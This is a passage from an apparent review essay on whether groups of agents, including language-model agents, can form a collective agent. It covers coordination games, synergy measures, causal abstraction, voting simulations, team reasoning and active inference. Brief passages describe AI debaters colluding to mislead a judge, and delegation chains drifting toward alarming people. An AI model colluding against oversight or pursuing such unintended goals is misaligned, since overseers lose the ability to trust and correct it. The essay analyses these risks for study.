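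Qwen3 failed in a stranger way. After feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, an agent might go back over the instructions repeatedly because no whole number lies between them. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the other agents had changed their guesses, but it failed to settle on a response. Riedl fixed this by adding a prompt instruction for agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. The fix makes Qwen3's results hard to compare with the others, because repeating a guess can itself help a group stop oscillating.

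### Related experiments from 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Riedl's synergy tests on newer models or a different task. In the closest study, *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) had groups of DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models play the same guessing game and compared them with people. They didn't measure synergy, but their simpler measures help explain why groups fail.

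In games where the feedback included the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of the error on average, while model groups overshot, correcting about 139%. In groups of 10 to 17, 19% of human players made the same guess throughout a game, which left the others with fewer changing guesses to adjust to. No model agent did this. Human groups also got faster from one game to the next, while most model groups hardly improved. However, model groups of two or three solved the game faster than people when the feedback was only "too high" or "too low".

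Counting how often agents stay put is a more direct way to look for roles than calculating synergy, and anyone can check the count against the record of a game. But it works only because the researchers already knew which kind of role to look for.

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, instead controlled which agents could see which others' past moves. Groups of ten Qwen2.5-7B agents played six games, including a version of sum-guessing. Agents imitated the moves they could see in five games and avoided them in the sixth. More visibility tended to help or make little difference where copying others served the group, as in sum-guessing. In a game about contributing to a common fund, groups did best when agents saw none of one another's moves, because visibility spread free-riding. Since the researchers decided who saw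 whom, these results are better evidence of interaction than a synergy score, though they come from one small model.

### What a synergy score leaves open

Even a perfectly measured synergy score would not show that a group is an agent, because synergy is common. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) uses O-information, a measure of the balance between redundancy and synergy, and proves that on average this balance shifts further towards synergy as systems grow. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) finds synergy between components inside a single language model. Riedl warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated cognition, since very simple learning agents can produce it.

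Synergy doesn't require a complicated mechanism either. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the example of three magnetic spins, each of which tends to point the opposite way from the other two. They can't all succeed, because there are only two directions, so at least two spins must match. If the three are otherwise random, one spin provides only 0.08 bits of information about another, but two together provide 0.33 bits about the third. This synergy arises even though each interaction involves only two spins. *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (2026) shows that a shared, randomly changing environment can create synergy even between units that don't interact directly. A news stream read by a group of AI agents might have a similar effect.

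The result also depends on how the researcher describes the group. If the two members of the exclusive-or group are counted as a single part, the synergy disappears. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine the parts, the target, the time step or the definition of redundancy, and they ask researchers to report these choices and try alternatives. Riedl also tried a different macro variable, replacing the group's error with a weighted combination of the guesses. But both variables summarise the same guesses, and neither represents a goal that the group might have had apart from the one in the prompt.

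Testing for a goal would require an intervention, such as moving the target halfway through a game without telling the agents, or replacing one agent with a program that always guesses 0, to see whether the group compensated. Riedl randomised the prompts, which shows that they changed how the groups coordinated, but kept the target the same throughout each game. Even if a group did recover, that would not make its goal emergent, because every agent was prompted to help the group reach the number.

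## Can causal models show when several agents act as one?

To find out whether a group has a goal, a researcher has to change the group's circumstances and watch what it does. Causal models describe the effects of such changes, called interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues used these models to define collective agency in a paper for the 2026 Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning. Roughly, several agents count as one if a simpler causal model that replaces them with a single agent correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

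### Causal models and games

A causal model consists of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and random noise. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who turns on a sprinkler to make his grass green. One variable is whether the sprinkler is on, and another is how green the grass is.

An intervention replaces one of the causal model's equations. If a neighbour switches the sprinkler on, the grass gets greener, but if the neighbour paints the grass green, the sprinkler doesn't change. Someone who only watched the garden would notice that green grass and running sprinklers go together, but not learn which affects the other.

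In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues extended causal models to situations with several decision-makers. In their "causal games", a decision has no equation until an agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for everything the agent might observe. A best response is a policy that earns an agent the highest expected payoff given everyone else's policies. Agents who all play best responses to one another are in a Nash equilibrium. The two self-driving cars are in one when both take the motorway, because either car's payoff would drop from 3 to 2 if it alone moved to the beach road.

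A game can have several equilibria. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate their notation with a classic case in which two people choose between the opera and a football match. The first gets a payoff of 2 if they meet at the opera and 1 if they meet at the football, and the second gets the reverse. Neither gets anything if they go to different events. Meeting at either event is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, and they meet only 4/9 of the time. A causal model of a game therefore has to represent every equilibrium that an intervention might lead to.

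### How each part decides

Suppose someone replaces Mr Jones's lawn with a kind of grass that needs less water. If he knows, he will water it less. To represent this, a modeller gives every ordinary variable a "mechanism variable" that specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the grass specifies how the grass responds to water, and the one for the sprinkler is Mr Jones's watering policy.

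Watering affects the grass, but among the mechanism variables the influence runs the other way, because how the grass responds to water affects the watering policy. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, so they look for this backward influence.

A change counts as an intervention on a mechanism only if the agent can learn of it. In the example of the mouse on the ice, moving the cheese in every trial qualifies because the mouse can adapt. Moving it in a single trial, after the mouse has settled on a habit, changes only an ordinary variable, and the mouse will go to the wrong square.

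Kenton and colleagues turned the definition into a procedure for finding agents by experiment. The experimenter varies one mechanism while holding all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether the remaining one responds. Two further checks show why it responds:

- Cut the effects of the decision. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, it would have no reason to adapt when the cheese moved. Anything that still changed would be changing for some other reason.
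- Cut the effects of whatever the decision responds to. If the mouse's position had no bearing on whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice. Its position is therefore only a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the correct game under certain assumptions, for example that every agent chooses optimally in every situation. The assumptions fail, for example, when a human and a robot assistant share a utility. The procedure then assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a mistake to fix in later work.

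This "mistake" is interesting to someone looking for collective agents, because one might reasonably describe a human and a perfectly loyal robot as a single agent. However, a common goal is not always enough. Jørgensen and colleagues give a game with shared payoffs in which two players who use best responses don't form a single agent.

### Agents relative to a goal and a rule

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to two things that the modeller chooses. One is a utility function, which gives a number for each outcome. The other is a rationality rule, which lists the acceptable policies in each context, where a context c is a setting of all the other mechanisms. If the rule is best response, the acceptable policies are

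R(c) = argmax_π E[U | π, c]

that is, the policies π with the highest expected utility U in that context. A part of the system is an agent relative to R and U if the policy it actually adopts is acceptable in every context. Other rules are possible, such as one that also accepts policies slightly below the best, which would suit AI agents better than perfect rationality does.

On its own, this definition would count a rock as an agent with a constant utility. An agent is therefore non-trivial only if there are two contexts, c and c′, in which it behaves differently given the same inputs:

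P(S | inputs, c) ≠ P(S | inputs, c′)

Here S is the agent's decision. A rock fails because it does the same thing in every context.

The condition excludes things that never adapt, but it still allows constant utilities. Suppose a mouse reverses direction whenever the ice gets more slippery, even if this takes it away from the cheese. Its behaviour varies between contexts, and every policy is a best response to a constant utility, so the mouse still counts as a non-trivial agent. One could fix this by also requiring the utility function to make some policies unacceptable, so that calling a system an agent could be wrong.

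### When a simple model can stand in for a detailed one

An engineer can predict the effect of heating a litre of gas from its temperature and pressure, without tracking its 10²² or so molecules. Other summaries of a system's parts are less reliable. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol, which researchers once thought was an important factor in heart disease. The total is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, which is why trials of diets that changed total cholesterol contradicted one another.

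Causal abstraction makes this idea exact. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) describes two ways to predict how an intervention will change the summary variables. One is to work out its effects in the detailed model and then summarise the result. The other is to translate the intervention into the simple model and predict the result there. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if both methods give the same answer for every intervention under consideration. A model that contains only total cholesterol does not meet this condition, because it has to give the same answer for both diets, while the detailed model gives different answers.

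Whether a causal model can treat several agents as one depends on which interventions are considered. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, imagine 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the members of a group are all equally likely to be swayed by each of two adverts. A simple model can replace the voters with three group totals if the only possible interventions are to run or withhold the adverts. If someone could also force voter 3 to vote yes, that intervention would have no clear counterpart in a model without individual voters. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) develops a looser version of the test for models that agree only roughly.

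Jørgensen and colleagues apply the same test to mechanism variables, which lets the agents adapt to each intervention. They require

P(τ(V) | y) = P*(V* | ω(y))

V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simple one. The function τ translates values from the detailed model into the simple one, and ω does the same for an intervention y. In both models, the agents settle into an equilibrium after the intervention, and if there are several equilibria, the two sets of outcomes must match. The abstraction is "strong" if every possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to a possible intervention on the detailed model.

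On this account, a group is a collective agent if a valid abstraction replaces its members with a single decision-maker that is an agent relative to some utility function and rationality rule.

### The actor and the critic

The actor-critic algorithm is the paper's main example. In its simplest version, the actor chooses action 0 or action 1. The action leads to state 0 or state 1, and the state determines the reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action and is penalised for the squared error of its prediction. The actor's payoff is the critic's prediction for the action it picks.

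Suppose state 1 follows action 0 with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.9. The critic's best prediction for action a is the average reward,

q_a = r₀(1 − s_a) + r₁s_a

where s_a is the probability of state 1 after action a, and r₀ and r₁ are the chances of a reward in states 0 and 1. If only state 1 brings a reward, the predictions are 0.2 and 0.9. If an experimenter moves the reward to state 0, they become 0.8 and 0.1.

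| Where the reward is | Prediction for action 0 | Prediction for action 1 | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Action 1 |
| State 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Action 0 |

The actor and critic together follow the reward, although neither has the goal of maximising it. The critic scores just as well for correctly predicting a low reward as a high one. The actor responds only to the critic's predictions. If the experimenter freezes these at 0.2 and 0.9 and then moves the reward to state 0, the actor keeps choosing action 1 and is rewarded only 10% of the time.

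The simple model leaves out the critic and has one agent that picks the action with the higher expected reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this agent makes the same choice as the pair for every combination of rewards and state probabilities. The simple model is therefore a strong abstraction, and its agent is a best-response agent whose utility is the reward. In the simple model, the state lies between the action and the reward, which explains why the pair has an incentive to influence the state.

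The proof requires the critic to predict correctly even for the action the actor doesn't take. Best response alone doesn't guarantee this, because the critic is penalized only for errors about the action taken. Suppose the reward is in state 1 and the critic predicts 0.2 for action 0 and, wrongly, 0 for action 1. The actor picks action 0, and the prediction for that action is right on average, so the critic never corrects its error about action 1. Both are playing best responses, yet the pair gets a reward 20% of the time when it could get one 90% of the time. In practice, designers avoid this by making the actor occasionally try other actions. Without this exploration, the pair may not behave like an agent that pursues the reward.

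### Parts that never adjust

The framework can also rule out collective agency. Proposition 16 of the paper concerns a decision-maker in the simple model that stands for one or more parts of the detailed system. It assumes that the simple model is a strong abstraction, and adds two conditions:

- None of the parts ever changes its policy, whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
- The translation into the simple model keeps all the information that the decision-maker acts on, so that different inputs stay different.

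The decision-maker is then not a non-trivial agent.

The proof compares any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each is produced by an intervention on the detailed system. The parts keep the same policies under both interventions, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. The translation preserves the inputs and the two models must agree, so the decision-maker also responds in the same way in both contexts, and therefore in all contexts.

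The condition on inputs exists because a crude model can make a fixed rule look adaptive. For example, a trading program might always buy on signal 1 and sell on signal 2, while a model of it records only that a signal arrived. If signal 1 goes from 10% to 90% of signals, the program seems to switch from mostly selling to mostly buying, although its rule hasn't changed.

Whether the proposition applies to a group of language models depends on what counts as a policy. The models' weights stay fixed during the naming game. If an agent's policy is the complete rule that turns any prompt into a reply, with its memory of past games as part of the prompt, the policy never changes. The group then can't be a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction that keeps everything the agents read. But an agent's policy could also be defined as how it currently plays, given its past games. Under that definition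 the policies do change, and the proposition doesn't apply. The modeller has to choose a definition, just as an observer has to decide whether a thermostat includes the designers who built it.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could provide assurance about AI debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method fails if the debaters collude. Proposition 16 would offer limited protection, because two systems that had learned to collude in training could keep doing so with fixed policies. They would still mislead the judge, even though they would not count as a non-trivial agent.

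### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well groups of voters can be modelled as single agents. They simulated five countries with 99 to 412 citizens each, 1,000 in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five. The number a measures how much the citizen gains from pollution, b how quickly the gain levels off, and d how much the citizen suffers from the world total. The interventions were like taxes, lowering a by different amounts for different citizens.

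In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form but with its own numbers A, B and D. Its best response is to pollute

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

Two identical countries with the invented values A = 4, B = 1 and D = 0.5 each pollute 1 unit in equilibrium. If a tax lowers A to 3 in one country, its pollution falls to 0.625 and the other country's rises to 1.125, because extra pollution does less harm when the total is lower.

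The researchers compared three ways of voting. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their utilities, and the country chooses the option with the highest total. Payments make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy, usually by charging each person for the loss that their report causes to others. Suppose three neighbours are deciding whether to install a bench worth 30 to Ann, 20 to Bob and −40 to Cem. The total is 10, so they install it. Without Ann's report, the total would be −20 and they would not install it. Her report leaves Bob and Cem worse off by 20 in total, so she pays 20. Claiming that the bench was worth 100 to her would change neither the decision nor her payment. Cem could block the bench by exaggerating his dislike, but he would then pay 50 for Ann and Bob's loss, which is more than the 40 he would save.

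In median voting, the country adopts the middle value of its citizens' preferred levels. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

To translate the taxes into the simple model, the researchers first estimated D/B for each country by taxing only the citizens of other countries, except for the random dictator, where they used the citizens' average. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of taxes to output A/B for every country, and tested the resulting predictions on 500 new sets. The baseline always predicted the same pollution levels as without taxes. The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries.

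| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the simple model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −89% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9% |

A VCG country is a perfect agent by construction, because adding up its citizens' utilities gives a utility of exactly the same form. The error that remains after the 95% drop therefore comes from the neural network, and doesn't mean that these countries are 95% agents. Median voting has no such guarantee. If the same citizen were always in the middle, the country would behave exactly like that citizen, but taxes can change which citizen is in the middle.

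### Less agency or more randomness?

Randomness explains the random dictator result better than a breakdown of collective agency does. Once the dictators have been drawn, each country plays a best response to the others with its dictator's utility, which has exactly the form that the simple model assumes. In any single vote, the countries are therefore as agent-like as under VCG. The simple model fails because it has to predict one number without information about who will be in charge. A rough calculation from the range of the citizens' preferences suggests that the draw alone would produce an error of about 5, even without taxes, which is close to the error of both the model and the baseline.

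A random dictatorship does lack the stable goal one expects of an agent. Its goal changes from one vote to the next, so nobody could use last year's vote to predict how the country would respond to a new treaty. But the table doesn't show whether a group's goal keeps changing or the group has no goal. To find out, one could hold the dictators fixed and measure the error again, or compare the range of outcomes the model predicts with the range that occurs.

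There is a deeper problem, which also affects the good results. Rearranging the formula for a country's best response gives

A/B = 2(q + (D/B)Q)

Any pollution levels are an equilibrium for some values of A/B. Suppose that in the two-country example, a tax on the first country perversely makes it pollute 2 units, while the second stays at 1. The simple model fits this perfectly if A rose from 4 to 7 in the first country and from 4 to 5 in the second. Since the network could set A/B freely for each set of taxes, a voting rule could not fail merely by being irrational. It could fail only if the taxes didn't determine the outcome, or if the network had trouble learning the connection between them.

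The low errors for VCG and median voting therefore show that the outcomes were predictable, which is weaker evidence of agency than it seems. The network also saw the taxes of all 1,000 citizens when it set A/B for each country, so a country's goal could depend on citizens of other countries. A stricter test would make each country's goal depend only on its own citizens, and would compare the simple model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without goals or equilibria. If the model with goals needed less data or did better on unfamiliar kinds of intervention, treating countries as agents would be justified.

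Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a theoretical illustration and deliberately kept it simple. The step that estimates D/B does test the model's assumptions, because an untaxed country that acts as the model assumes should change its pollution linearly as the world total changes. They recovered the slope exactly for VCG. It would be useful to know how close to linear the relationship is for median voting.

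### How much the modeller decides

The freedom to choose a translation is a problem for causal abstraction in general. Researchers use causal abstraction to explain neural networks by looking for a translation between a network's internal activity and the steps of a simple algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated translation can match any network to any algorithm.

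They also showed this in practice on a task where a language model must work out who receives something in a sentence. The translations reached 100% accuracy even on untrained language models with random weights. The theorem no longer applies if the translation has to be linear, meaning that it can only rotate, stretch and combine the network's internal values. But nobody knows whether networks store all their information linearly.

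The theorem is about neural networks, not groups of agents, but the simulation of the countries has a similar weakness. Jørgensen and colleagues put few restrictions on how interventions are translated, arguing that any further limits should depend on the application. Beckers and Halpern had warned that choosing this translation separately from the translation of the variables can hide important differences between two models. They prefer to derive it from the translation of the variables, which gives the modeller less freedom to make a poor abstraction look good.

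The modeller also chooses which agents belong to the group and which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out what an agent ultimately wants, their procedure will label an intermediate step as the goal. For example, a team that raises its test scores to win a contract would appear to want high scores for their own sake if the model left out the contract.

A valid abstraction shows that we can treat a group as an agent, but not that we have to. A VCG country's utility is the sum of its citizens' utilities, so anyone who knows the citizens can predict what the country will do without mentioning a collective. The actor and critic are a better example of an emergent goal, since neither tries to maximise the reward that the pair pursues. List's criterion is stricter than the causal one, because it requires that we can't explain what a group does without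 treating it as an agent.

*Explaining collective agency* argues for examining the inner workings of collective agents instead of treating them as black boxes. Its disagreement with Jørgensen and colleagues may be smaller than it sounds. They define collective agency by behaviour, but their proof for the actor and critic depends on knowing exactly how each part decides. An outsider studying a real group without this knowledge would have to rely on experiments and could test only some of the possible interventions.

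### Learning and language models

The models in the paper describe agents that have already reached an equilibrium. They apply however the agents got there, but they leave out learning. As Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge, agents that learn at the same time can keep adjusting to one another's strategies in a cycle and never settle. For example, two pricing programs might undercut each other until prices are very low, then both raise them and start again. An equilibrium model can't be used to determine whether such a pair is an agent, even if the cycle is regular enough to predict.

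The paper includes no experiments on language models. Besides debate, it suggests applying the framework to language models that interact through messages or shared memory, to assess whether they have formed a collective agent and what that agent seems to be pursuing.

Such an experiment would have to test whether the group adapts as a single agent with the proposed goal would. To avoid the problem with the simulated countries, the researcher would need to fix the goal and the translation before testing them on new interventions. Language models' replies are partly random and rarely exact best responses, so the researcher would also have to decide how much error to allow.

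For now, people who assess AI risks must rely on weaker evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists emergent collective agency as a risk, especially in open environments where agents persist and form norms. The evidence it cites includes the spontaneous conventions in groups of language models and Riedl's finding that agents took on stable roles, but neither result came from a test for a group goal.

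## What would lead a group to become an agent?

The criteria discussed so far apply to a group that already exists and acts. A developer about to connect fifty agents would rather know beforehand whether the group will become an agent itself. Jørgensen and colleagues leave that question to future work. Game theory, evolutionary biology, neuroscience and systems theory each offer possible conditions for this, though researchers worked out most of them for people and animals.

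### Why a common goal is not enough

Agents with the same goal do not necessarily form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in an appendix. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each receives a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ.

A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents that play best responses may settle on either 1 and 1 or 0 and 0. At 0 and 0, either agent's payoff would drop from 1 to nothing if it switched alone. The single-agent model is not a valid abstraction because it has only one possible outcome, while the detailed model has two.

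The agents act as one if they follow "first-mover rationality". Each imagines that it moves first and that the other then responds as well as it can. Each expects that choosing 0 would lead the other to choose 0, for a payoff of 1, while choosing 1 would lead to a payoff of 2, so both choose 1. To reason like this, an agent needs correct beliefs about who else is an agent and what they want.

Neither agent actually moves first, but this does no harm as long as both expect the same outcome. But in the game where two players choose between an opera and a football match, each expects the other to follow, so each goes to their own favourite event and ends up alone.

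### Asking what "we" should do

Game theorists call the game with payoffs of 1 and 2 "Hi-Lo". Gold and Colman (2018) explain in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* why standard game theory has trouble with it. Each player should choose the high option only if they expect the other to, so neither has an initial reason to choose it.

It doesn't help if the players care about each other. Suppose player i values an outcome at

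λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

where x_i and x_j are the two payoffs and λ is the weight on i's own. The payoffs in Hi-Lo are always equal, so this comes to x_i whatever λ is, and the problem is unchanged. Assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose either option doesn't work either. It makes the high option worth 1 on average and the low option worth 0.5, but a rational opponent would reach the same conclusion and choose the high option for certain, which contradicts the assumption.

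Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people solve such games by "team reasoning". *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) describes a player who asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". The player looks for the combination of choices that is best for the group, then does their own part in it. This works if one combination is uniquely best and both players know that they both reason this way.

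First-mover rationality and team reasoning agree about Hi-Lo but not about every game. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that hunter gets 8 and the other gets nothing. In Gold and Sugden's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people fish the same waters. Both get 3 if both take a moderate catch and 2 if both take a large one. If only one takes a large catch, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1.

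| Game | Best response | First-mover rationality | Team reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | Both high or both low | Both high | Both high |
| Stag Hunt | Both stag or both hare | Both stag | Both stag |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both take a large catch | Both take a large catch | Both take a moderate catch, if the team wants the highest total |
| Opera or football | They may meet at either event | Each goes to their own favourite | No unique answer, since both events give the same total |

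Team reasoning can therefore unite agents whose interests conflict, but it needs a team goal and doesn't help when several outcomes are equally good. For example, the agents in the naming game couldn't have used it to decide which letter to choose.

Gold and Colman say that virtually everyone chooses the high option in experiments. This fits team reasoning, but people may simply be drawn to the bigger number. Gold and Colman object that it isn't rational to act on a number just because it stands out. That is a fair point about rationality, but predicting whether a group will coordinate may not require the choice to be rational.

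Changing the payoffs would better show whether agents reason as a team or respond individually to each other. Suppose two agents have settled on both choosing 1, and an experimenter raises the payoff for both choosing 0 from 1 to 3. Best-responding agents would keep choosing 1, because each would get nothing by switching alone, whereas team reasoners would both switch to 0. This test would be easy to run on language models.

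Team reasoning becomes risky if the other player may not use it. Suppose each hunter in the Stag Hunt reasons as a team member with probability p, independently of the other, and otherwise hunts hares. If team reasoners hunt the stag, the pair can expect

18p² + 16p(1 − p) + 14(1 − p)²

This beats the 14 they would get from hares only if p is above 0.75. A group may therefore fail to act as one because its members have too little confidence in one another, even if most of them are willing.

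The theory offers less explanation of why anyone would start to think as a member of a team. Bacharach treated this as a psychological matter of how a person happens to frame the problem. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show this way of thinking to be rational, and think moral reasons are a more promising basis for it. In a language model, a prompt might supply the frame, since prompt wording changed how Riedl's groups coordinated. The goal would then probably come from whoever wrote the prompt.

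### Selection and internal conflict

Team reasoning, in which members ask what "we" should do, isn't necessary for a group to pursue a goal, since termites build mounds without it. Evolution can also lead a group to become an agent. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described how units that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies.

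Such a transition is hard to complete because selection within a group can undo what selection between groups favours. Suppose a company runs teams of five AI agents, and a helpful agent gives up 1 point to give each of its four teammates 1 point. If all five help, each scores 4 − 1 = 3, for a total of 15. If one stops helping, it scores 4, the others score 2 each, and the total falls to 12. Copying the highest-scoring agents will therefore spread the one that doesn't help, while copying the highest-scoring teams will spread the helpers.

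In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if its traits have a "unity of purpose", meaning that they work towards one overall goal. Internal conflict undermines that unity, but organisms have several ways to limit it. Most animals grow from a single cell, so their cells are nearly identical genetically, and most of those cells can pass on their genes only through the success of the whole body. Honeybee colonies also limit conflict, because workers eat eggs that other workers lay. These controls sometimes fail, as when a line of cells multiplies at the body's expense and becomes a cancer.

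Biologists have very good evidence that these transitions happened. But the transitions took many generations, so they are a poor guide to what a newly assembled group will do within an afternoon. They are more relevant to training. It is still conjecture, but if the theory carries over, agents that developers reward and copy as whole teams should become more unified than agents they rank individually.

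### Groups that predict their surroundings

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats perception and action as two ways of avoiding surprise. An agent has a model of how the world produces what it observes. It can change its beliefs to fit an observation, or act so that its observations fit what it expects. Its preferences count as expectations too, so an agent that prefers warmth expects to be warm and moves towards the fire. The quantity it keeps low is called free energy:

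F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is the observation, s is the state of the world, and q(s) is what the agent believes about that state. The first term measures how far these beliefs are from the ones its model would justify, and the second measures how surprising the observation is.

The theory applies to anything that maintains a boundary called a "Markov blanket", a set of variables through which all influence between its inside and outside passes. If we know the values of these variables, learning about the outside gives us no more information about the inside. A group with its own Markov blanket would count as an agent, even if its members are also agents.

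*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) adds an account of how members come to work together. In its example, six friends in a dark room each touch a different part of an elephant. They can combine their reports only because they share a language and ideas such as "trunk" and "leg". More generally, the paper argues that agents that interact come to share parts of their models, which makes them more predictable to one another. Shared goals then follow from the shared models.

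The theory predicts that groups whose members exchange beliefs and keep a stable boundary will become agents. But it sets a low bar for agency. Friston and colleagues hold that everything that exists can be described as making inferences, and they explicitly include rocks. The theory therefore won't help much in telling an agent from a mere collection unless researchers also specify which model the group has and how well that model predicts the group's behaviour.

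Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, do this for a simulated group that repeatedly chose between three slot machines. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other two 20%. One member passed on the result, between 4 and 100 members voted on the next choice, and one member acted on the votes. The researchers then fitted the same kind of model to the whole group as they had used for each voter, and estimated how consistently the group chose the machine it rated best.

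When the voters were identical and the acting member chose each option with probability proportional to its votes, the group was exactly as consistent as a single voter. It was far more consistent when the acting member always chose the option with the most votes. For example, if each of 100 voters picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time, the group picks the best machine 60% of the time under the first rule and nearly always under the second. When voters wanted different outcomes, the group became much more erratic, which fits Okasha's point about unity of purpose.

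Waade and colleagues set the group's boundary by hand, so they studied what an existing group agent is like, not how one forms. They suggest using simulated evolution to test whether selection between groups makes members more altruistic, but did not run that experiment.

Other work suggests that a match between members and group is hard to achieve. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) shows that a collective of specially designed agents carries out a form of inference at the group level. But the match is "very fragile", and simple changes to the agents' models or interactions break it. If this holds more widely, a group of predictive agents won't usually form a larger predictive agent.

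The members don't have to be predictive agents at all, though. Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, simulated schools of 4 to 256 golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. Each fish swam more slowly where it was darker and responded to its neighbours, and none could tell in which direction the water got darker. Their differences in speed contain that information:

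v_i − v_j ≈ κ θ · (x_i − x_j)

Here v is a fish's speed, x is its position, θ is how steeply the water darkens and in which direction, and κ is a negative number that measures how much darkness slows the fish. The speeds and positions of two fish give only the part of θ that lies along the line between them, and a third fish off that line gives the rest.

The estimate for the whole school scored 0.97 with 64 fish and 0.54 with 256, where 1 is a perfect match with the true direction. The score was lower for the larger school partly because the true direction varies across it. For local groups, the score fell to near zero when Heins shuffled the speeds of nearby fish. Larger schools also spent more of their time in dark water, but this advantage of size shrank when the fish stopped responding to one another.

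These controls show that the school has a capability that depends on interaction. Whether the school makes an inference is less clear. Heins calculated the estimate from speeds that no fish collects, just as a meteorologist could calculate a temperature gradient from a row of thermometers without the row being an agent. The better evidence for inference is that the estimate, combined with the school's tendency to keep going, predicted where the school went next. Even so, Heins only hypothesizes that the school's movements carry out the inference.

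### Adding people and tools

Miehling and colleagues argue that a system can have more agency than any of its parts if simple agents interact with one another, with people and with their surroundings. They build on Kenton and colleagues' definition and require that the system choose actions that serve an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Each of these abilities comes in degrees, so a group could gain agency gradually.

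A group of AI agents could become an agent itself in several ways. Its members can use tools to test their predictions, and may learn what causes what by correcting their errors. If they tell one another how confident they are, they may notice mistakes that each would miss alone. They can also delegate. When one agent sets a subgoal for another, the pair chooses some of its own goals, although each agent only chooses how to reach the goal it received. The longer the chain of subgoals, the less the original human request constrains the last one.

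Delegation seems to me the most plausible route to an unintended goal in today's systems. Suppose a charity asks an agent to raise more money. That agent asks a second to get more people to open the charity's emails, and the second asks a third to write more alarming subject lines. If the agents keep finding new ways to alarm people after donations have stopped rising, the goal of alarming people predicts the system's behaviour better than the charity's request does. But the third agent already has that goal, so the group's goal would not be emergent.

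Miehling and colleagues make their argument in a position paper without experiments, and they acknowledge that such capabilities are not automatic. They described language models as poor at causal reasoning in early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so groups may now have less to add. Including people in the group can also make the test too easy. For example, a thermostat and a resident who calls an electrician when the house gets cold will together adapt to faulty wiring, but only the resident does any adapting.

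### What AI agents might find easier

Jørgensen and colleagues note that AI agents may interact with copies of themselves or have access to one another's parameters, which may call for different ideas of rationality. They leave the details to future work, so much of what follows is conjecture.

Copies of a language model could solve Hi-Lo without team reasoning. If two copies see the same prompt and their replies involve no randomness, they must make the same choice. Each then only has to compare both choosing 0 with both choosing 1, and picks 1. People can't rely on this, because even identical twins have different memories. The argument is weaker for copies that have different prompts and some randomness in their replies, as they usually do.

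Being identical is a disadvantage when agents need to do different things. The two self-driving cars do best if one takes the motorway and the other the beach road, for an average of 4. Identical cars without randomness always take the same road and get at most 3. If both follow the same random rule and can't communicate, they do best by each taking the motorway 80% of the time, for an average of 3.2. One message assigning the roads raises the average to 4, so fast communication could matter more than shared weights.

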